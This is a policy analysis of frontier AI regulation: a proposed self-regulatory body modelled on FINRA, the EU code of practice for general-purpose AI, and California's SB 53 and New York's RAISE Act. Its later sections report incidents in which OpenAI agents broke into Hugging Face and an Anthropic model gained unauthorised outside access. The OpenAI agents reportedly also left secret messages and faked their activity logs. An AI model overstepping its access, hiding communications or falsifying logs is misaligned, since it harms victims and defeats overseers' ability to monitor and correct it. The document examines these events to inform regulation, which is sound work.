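In mid-July the plan was with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and President Trump had not yet reviewed it. On 3 September Hoefer wrote that the administration was "reportedly considering" such a body. The White House does not appear to have announced a decision since.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. The September commitments created no such regulator, and Trump opposes the kind of federal law needed to make membership compulsory. The idea still has well-placed supporters. Bessent sits on the task force, led by former SEC chair Jay Clayton, that has until February to settle the government's approach to AI. But the task force has concentrated on existing law, which could support only a version with voluntary membership.

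According to Thomas, such a version could start with the President using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor an agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The developers would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. Thomas expects early members to have more say in setting norms, which would probably carry over into a permanent system. That would encourage companies to join, and is also a good reason to include people other than the developers in the drafting from the start.

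### The case for the model

The strongest practical argument for the plan is that a self-regulatory organisation could pay market wages. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which no civil service pay scale allows. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would cover ten such engineers and leave nothing for computers. A self-regulatory organisation also would not depend on Congress for its budget each year.

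Thomas would fund the regulator through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million for every $100 billion that customers spent. Foreign developers and users of open models would contribute whenever they rented American computers, and no laboratory would supply enough of the budget to threaten the regulator by withholding payment.

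Companies would lend staff to the committees that draft the rules, and the body's permanent staff would run the tests. Thomas also proposes that each developer name safety officers, who would meet across companies and could report new risks directly to the board. If officers needed a licence from the body to approve a safety evaluation, they would risk losing it by approving a bad one. They could also take the licence to another employer, which would make it easier to refuse approval.

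The other main attraction is speed. The body could update a benchmark as soon as developers had learned to beat it, much as FINRA can change minor rules quickly. But a new benchmark can decide whether a model passes, and Northlight would not consider an update minor if it made Tern fail. Somebody would have to decide which updates could skip prior comment. Allowing too few to skip it would make the system slow, and allowing too many would make it unfair.

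A common rule would also relieve the pressure on companies to cut testing when their rivals do. Anthropic cited this pressure when it dropped an earlier safety guarantee, writing that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But any binding law could solve this problem, whether a private body or a government agency applied it.

Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom over hiring, funding and procedure. But he argues that it never does, and that it has repeatedly given this freedom to self-regulatory organisations instead. He adds that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the board of a private non-profit. Protection from dismissal would be valuable in a year when officials restricted one company's models but not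 similar ones.

### When companies pay their examiner

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis as the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Banks that sold mortgage bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds, and an agency that gave low ratings could lose the next fee to a competitor. The paper is by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations.

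The analogy is weaker for a body like FINRA, because a company that must join it cannot take its fee to a more lenient examiner. It applies more closely to Anthropic's plan, under which developers would hire their own evaluators. It also applies to the first, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, when a company could withdraw both its funding and access to its models. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have one agreement cover both multiyear funding and access to models, including those a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

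Compulsory membership would not remove every conflict. An examiner may go easy on a company that could soon offer a better job, and public governors may come to see things as the industry does. Nguyen and colleagues call the second problem "composition drift" and doubt that the make-up of a board is enough to protect its independence. They would divide the work into three parts:

1. Safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from an AI company should influence these.
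2. Shared testing tools. Companies could pay for these through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which could make them available to every evaluator.
3. The evaluations themselves. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run these. The authors suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

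This would address the most important conflict, since a company that pays the people who define "safe" can influence every later test. It should also be affordable, because writing specifications costs far less than running large models for weeks. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from. Annual appropriations from Congress would bring back the uncertainty that the FINRA model is meant to avoid, and a charity's donors may own shares in AI companies.

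Specifications and tools are also hard to separate. Suppose a specification forbids Tern from helping a novice make a nerve agent. Whether Tern passes will depend on how the testing software scores a half-correct answer, and under this plan AI companies would pay for that software. The people who write the specifications would therefore need the power to inspect and reject the tools.

Nguyen and colleagues would also certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result, because models change and the science of measuring them is immature. That makes sense for a model already in use. But sound processes can still produce a dangerous model, so reviewers deciding whether to allow a release would need to judge Tern itself as well as Northlight's processes.

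### The advantage to established companies

FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen, so each member would have more influence over the rules. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warned of a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, Steele (2026) accepts self-regulation only as one part of AI regulation.

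Thomas replies that compliance would not keep newcomers out, because a company that can spend billions on training can afford the tests. This is convincing on cost, but an inexpensive rule can still favour one company over another. A power to withdraw models after release, for example, would be harder on developers of open models than on Anthropic. That power might be justified, but the companies it favours should not be able to decide that among themselves. Thomas would leave the rules for open models to the supervising agency. This avoids the problem, but it also leaves the people who use those models without a say in the private body.

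He also expects rivalry to make the body enforce its rules, because each developer will want the others examined. Nasdaq's history casts doubt on this. Its dealers were rivals too, but they all gained from wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and their own association failed to stop them from keeping those gaps wide. AI developers could likewise all benefit from short reviews and low pass marks. Rivalry would help most with rules that affect companies differently, and much less where every member wants the same weak rule.

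Hoefer, who supports the idea, would not let members decide which companies the body covers. He would also end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress renewed it. A renewal vote would force the body to defend its record, but companies that had adapted to the rules, or profited from them, would be the best-organised lobby for keeping them.

### Findings that threaten national security

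A FINRA inspection might uncover fraud, but Nguyen and colleagues note that none has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI regulator would do so routinely. If its staff found a reliable way to make Tern attack a power station, their report would be a guide to the attack. The regulator would also hold unreleased models from every major laboratory, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

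Too little protection would put those models and findings at risk, but too much could turn the body into an extension of the intelligence services or lead its staff to avoid testing the most sensitive abilities. Nguyen and colleagues would let a small group of intelligence officials advise on threats but not write the tests, and would divide results into three tiers: a public rating for each model, confidential findings for its developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these tiers settled in advance because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. The White House's refusal to release any part of its own review framework supports that worry.

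The tiers would still make appeals difficult. Northlight might receive a poor public rating because of a classified finding that its staff could not read. It could challenge the rating only if some of its lawyers and engineers had security clearances. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances this testing would require. This is one of his reasons for excluding foreign companies from membership, even though their models would have to meet the same rules.

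An American industry body would have trouble winning trust abroad as well. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept its certificates, and would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. For the long run, Google proposes mutual recognition, with each country testing its own companies' models and accepting the others' approvals.

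### Whether a private body may hold this power

American courts do not allow Congress to give a private body governmental power without supervision. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, relied on this principle when FINRA tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington found, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to Hoefer.

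The Supreme Court rejected a related argument in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculates the figures that the Federal Communications Commission uses to set how much telecoms firms pay into a subsidy fund. The Court allowed this because the company's role was advisory and the commission kept the final decision.

On this reasoning, a private AI body could probably write tests, run them and recommend that Tern stay off the market, as long as an agency reviewed the recommendation before it took effect. It is less clear what happens if the body has not finished its tests. Under a compulsory system, Northlight could lose months of sales with no formal decision to appeal. A deadline for the agency to step in would help, whether or not the Constitution requires one.

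Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a legal group that favours free markets, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, as the foundation did in a July brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Constitution's Appointments Clause controls how people who exercise executive power take office, usually through Senate confirmation. FINRA's inspectors and rule-writers enforce federal law without any such appointment. SEC approval of FINRA's rules does not fully answer the objection, which is about who conducts the inspections and writes the rules. Judges may be reluctant to accept the argument because doing so would disrupt the supervision of thousands of brokerage firms, but they would have less reason to hesitate over a new AI body with no established supervisory role.

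The objection also conflicts with one of the main reasons for choosing a private body. Thomas wants only the board to be able to remove its members, so that a president cannot punish them for an unwelcome decision. In Morgan's view, that would make them officials who answer to nobody with a constitutional mandate. Congress could let the President appoint and dismiss the board, but the board would then be under roughly as much political control as an ordinary agency.

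Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds a similar conflict between accountability and speed. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts how the SEC began in 1934 with powers it hoped never to use against the self-governing stock exchanges. Congress expanded those powers in 1975 after the exchanges fell short, and the SEC has since controlled more of the rules and reviewed more of the decisions. Frazier expects an AI body to gain federal approvals and appeals in the same way, until it is about as slow as the agency it was meant to replace.

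Frazier would set up several smaller private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. They could test models and suggest remedies, but fines and bans would either stay with the government or take effect only after prompt government review. This would make it clearer who was responsible for a refusal. But a general model such as Tern would need review by several bodies, and no existing agency is the obvious one to handle the risk that a model escapes human control. Frazier also wants evaluators to compete, which could let developers choose the most lenient one. To prevent that, he relies on CAISI to set minimum standards and decide which models count as frontier models, so CAISI would still need more money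 and staff than it has now.

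## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has the kind of binding law that a compulsory American regulator would need. Its AI Act entered into force in 2024, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm, must also test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that Anthropic later proposed for American law.

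The Act does not specify how thoroughly Northlight would have to test Tern, or when it would have to bring in outsiders. A code of practice fills in those details, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

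A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act but must prove in some other way that it meets them. The first formal questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, suggest how it will judge such proof. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected developers either to have signed or to be complying with the code's three chapters "another way". If he is right, Northlight could refuse to sign but would still have to show that its own methods did the same job as the code, so the people who wrote the code would also have set the standard for companies that rejected it.

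### How the experts drafted it

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts in September 2024 to write the code. They chaired four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. They missed their May 2025 target and published the final code on 10 July. Anyone could read the three drafts, whereas the White House has kept its framework secret.

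Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. According to Euronews (2025), two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, made a similar complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

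The case for separate workshops is reasonable, since the safety chapter binds only a few companies and their engineers know which tests are feasible and what they cost. But the other participants did not hear the companies' arguments, so they could not respond to them.

The process was harder to defend in its last four months, because the experts published no further draft between March and July and the public could not comment on the final changes. Participants saw an overview of the finished text at a closing meeting on 3 July, a week before publication, according to Tech Policy Press. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

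The campaign groups also objected to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. In June 2025 they filed a conflict-of-interest complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They said they went to the Ombudsman because the Commission had failed to respond to them directly (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

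The Commission was also guarded with members of the European Parliament. In March 2025, several members who had negotiated the AI Act wrote that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that legislators had agreed, according to ANSA (2025). A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the Commission would reply in due course and that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". This addressed neither their complaint nor the wider one about access. Brando Benifei, one of the negotiators, found a meeting with AI Office staff more encouraging and thought they might reverse the changes.

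According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some observers applauded the drafting process as inclusive but found that its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. Both obstacles favour companies that can assign full-time staff to a consultation. A writers' association, for example, can send comments on three long drafts in five months, but it will struggle to check whether a proposed test for nerve-agent knowledge makes sense.

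### What companies asked for and what changed

Industry groups objected to the code from the beginning. In December 2024, Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that the first draft went beyond the AI Act and would burden American companies disproportionately. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes. Three parts of the safety chapter show how far such objections succeeded.

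The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, companies had to assess only four of them. Discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies could choose to consider, and automated AI research was no longer listed separately. The shorter list suited companies that had complained of overreach, though this does not prove that they caused the change.

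The final chapter kept the four compulsory risks but restored some of what the members of parliament wanted. Companies must now also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The third draft would have let Northlight ignore the possibility that employers using Tern would reject older applicants on a huge scale. Northlight now has to consider whether that is a systemic risk, although it makes the first judgement itself. The final chapter did not restore automated AI research to the list of named risks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked for American law to cover it.

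Companies also objected to the rules on outside evaluation. The second draft called for them to give external evaluators enough time, engineering help and computing power, with few restrictions on access to the model. Industry commenters said this went far beyond normal practice, in which a company admits selected assessors under strict conditions. They wanted the code to accept other forms of scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper, welcomed several improvements but still called some provisions "overly complex" and said the field was not ready to carry them out.

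The final chapter requires outside evaluation before release, with two exceptions. A company may skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the first gives companies more discretion. For example, Northlight could decide that Tern was no riskier than its previous model and release it without outside evaluation. The AI Office could challenge that decision, but probably only after the release.

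The industry got less of what it wanted on reporting. In comments on the second draft, it asked that companies be required to update their reports on a model only when they judged that its risks had changed substantially. The final version of the chapter requires an update when a company has reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds. It also requires updates at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions.

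A company must send its first report by the time it releases the model. If it sends an interim version by then, it can send the full report up to 15 working days later. Officials may therefore have no time to read the report before release, and the company doesn't have to wait for their response. The American framework at least lets officials examine a model before release.

The code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Northlight would have to define levels of risk, explain which levels it considered acceptable and follow its own criteria when deciding whether to release Tern. The AI Office could find those criteria inadequate, but the code does not specify how much help with a chemical weapon is too much. Companies that lost an argument over the code's wording could still get some of what they wanted when they wrote their own criteria.

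CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement by a trade association for technology companies, still called the final code a disproportionate burden. Companies can win several concessions and want more, so such complaints do not disprove the campaigners' case. But the six-month updates and the return of fundamental rights are hard to reconcile with a claim that companies controlled the outcome. Members of parliament also changed the text through a public letter.

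### Who signed

About 26 companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). The Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

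Meta refused to sign the code. Fourteen months later it signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, perhaps because those promises were vaguer and carried no penalties. Bertuzzi reported that the Trump administration had accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. However, Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline and keep operating in Europe.

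Signing also gives a company a continuing role through the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to help them apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, and its rules of procedure and membership are public. Questions such as what makes a new model "similarly safe" to an old one could matter as much as the drafting did. Companies can discuss these questions with the regulator on the taskforce, without the writers, academics and campaigners who commented on the drafts.

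### The Commission's powers and first cases

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

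The EU kept the enforcement date even though it delayed other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that the proposed delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

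According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions with companies. It calls these its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers only when they are not enough. These discussions can fix problems quickly, but outsiders cannot see what the office asked for or what it let pass.

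Staff numbers also limit what the office can do. It had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and people who work with developers can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. Otherwise, information about what happens before release comes mainly from the companies' own reports.

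The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. They went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. Companies had tried to loosen the requirements for external evaluation a year earlier.

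The first serious test concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and made formal requests. In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

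By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to anonymous Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent questions and was assessing the replies. It has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and in October it was still working on the procedure for doing so. Under a draft described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

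Lawyers doubt whether the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The code may not strengthen that argument much. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed its safety chapter, under which companies commit to managing risks throughout a model's development. But the code creates no legal duties beyond those in the Act, as the law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out. If the exemption covers testing, the Commission could not fine either company merely for breaking its commitments under the code.

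Politics could also slow enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". In November three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code in full. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including computing power figures and test results.

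## California and New York: laws that enforce the companies' own safety frameworks

The European code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and California's law rests on a similar idea. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, a developer writes its own safety rules and the state can fine it for breaking them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law creates a release gate, so a company can launch a model without anyone's approval. Companies influence this kind of regulation both by lobbying over the law and by writing the frameworks that the state enforces.

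### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The operations include any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), such a developer must:

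1. Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year.
2. Publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
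3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but the company can set another reasonable schedule.
4. Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
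5. Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evade control. Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold don't need a framework. They must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

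Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident as required, makes a misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework.

The penalty for breaking a framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But vague promises are as hard to enforce under these laws as in the September commitments, so the penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose.

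### A framework that changes before a launch

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI developers, warned that many of them were quietly weakening their safety commitments, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

Suppose Northlight now earns $600 million a year. In its framework, it promises to send any model that scores above 35 per cent on a chemical weapons test to outside testers before release. Its model Tern scores 38 per cent. On 1 March Northlight raises the threshold to 40 per cent, and on 10 March it releases Tern without outside testing.

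SB 53 does not forbid this. If the change is "material", Northlight must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, by 31 March, which is three weeks after Tern's release. The Act does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, so Northlight could write that its competitors use a higher line. But the report on Tern is due by 10 March and must summarise the test results and the role of outside evaluators. A careful reader could compare that report with the old framework and notice the change.

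The Attorney General would have a good case if Northlight released Tern before changing the framework, or if it never published the change. He could also sue if Northlight implied in the report that Tern had met the old standard, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. He might argue that the old framework was binding until Northlight published the new one, but the 30-day period suggests that a change can take effect before the public sees it.

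Even if he won, the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 15 hours of Northlight's revenue. SB 53 gives him no power to restore the 35 per cent line or take Tern off the market.

He might hear about the change sooner from an employee. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, so "illusion" is too strong. But Northlight's change may be legal, so an engineer outside the safety team who reported it might have no protection.

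In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a dispute arose over OpenAI's safety framework. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The state does not appear to have taken any public action over the claim.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, *SB 1047* (2024), would have given the state a much larger role. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual safety certifications, publish summaries and charge fees. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

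In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of policing their safety practices beforehand, and it opposed the new division. In August, legislators removed the division from the bill and sharply limited the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government.

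The bill that reached Newsom still required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him that the dangers were "hypothetical". He vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. But he later supported SB 53, which also covers only very large models and places its main duties on even fewer companies, so this objection cannot fully explain why he treated the two bills differently.

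Newsom then appointed an expert working group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach of "trust but verify", and Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what legislators had since changed "to address opposition concerns". The largest changes were:

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
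|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Power to redefine who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from a state department |

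What remained was mostly trust. The latest amendments were dated 5 September, and the committee held its hearing on 11 September. Its staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

The list is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the legislature's staff gave the reason for the changes. It does not show which company asked for which change. The opponents on record were mostly trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. Anthropic supported the bill, alongside unions and civil society groups. OpenAI supported it only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A month before the signing, OpenAI warned Newsom in a public letter that young companies often could not absorb the costs of compliance. The higher revenue threshold addresses that concern, but removing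 audits and cutting the penalty mainly helped companies large enough to be covered.

The final Act also matches what the industry was already doing. Its opening findings state that the major developers had made publishing a safety framework an "industry best practice". The main change for those companies was that the state could now enforce their frameworks.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would have set a legal standard for releases without requiring an official to approve them.

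Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators reached a compromise with her in December, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

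The amended law takes most of its text from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. They also won a new office in the Department of Financial Services with broad powers to write and enforce rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. That office could be the most important difference from California, where no agency has a general power to specify what a framework must contain. New York might, for example, require Northlight to state a measurable limit, though companies will presumably lobby over those rules too.

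### The Hugging Face attack and the first enforcement

SB 53's reporting rules had their first serious test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

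Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the risk condition would be the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

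They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR's investigation found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. Whether the incident meets the risk condition is also less settled than the state's answer suggests, since SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a route to catastrophe and about 700 agents took part in this one. The official answered before METR published its findings, so the state has good reason to reconsider the question.

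The narrow definition results partly from lobbying in 2025. One concession to the California bill's opponents limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. New York and Illinois then used the same definition in their own laws, so the concession now limits what companies must report in all three states.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not cover agents that escape onto the internet and are caught before they break into anything, which is when a warning would be most useful.

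Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the protections might be necessary but that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made much the same argument to Newsom a year earlier. The effect on smaller developers depends on how legislators draft the new duty. If they attached it to large developers, companies earning under $500 million would be exempt. If they attached it to incident reporting, it would apply to every developer above the computing threshold.

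California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Those older laws may be more useful to him, because he wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and SB 53 allows only fines. California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53 so far.

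### Verifying what the companies report

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The Hugging Face case fits that prediction. The victim detected the attack, OpenAI chose to disclose its role, and outside researchers could examine only what OpenAI let them see. They also had to agree not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

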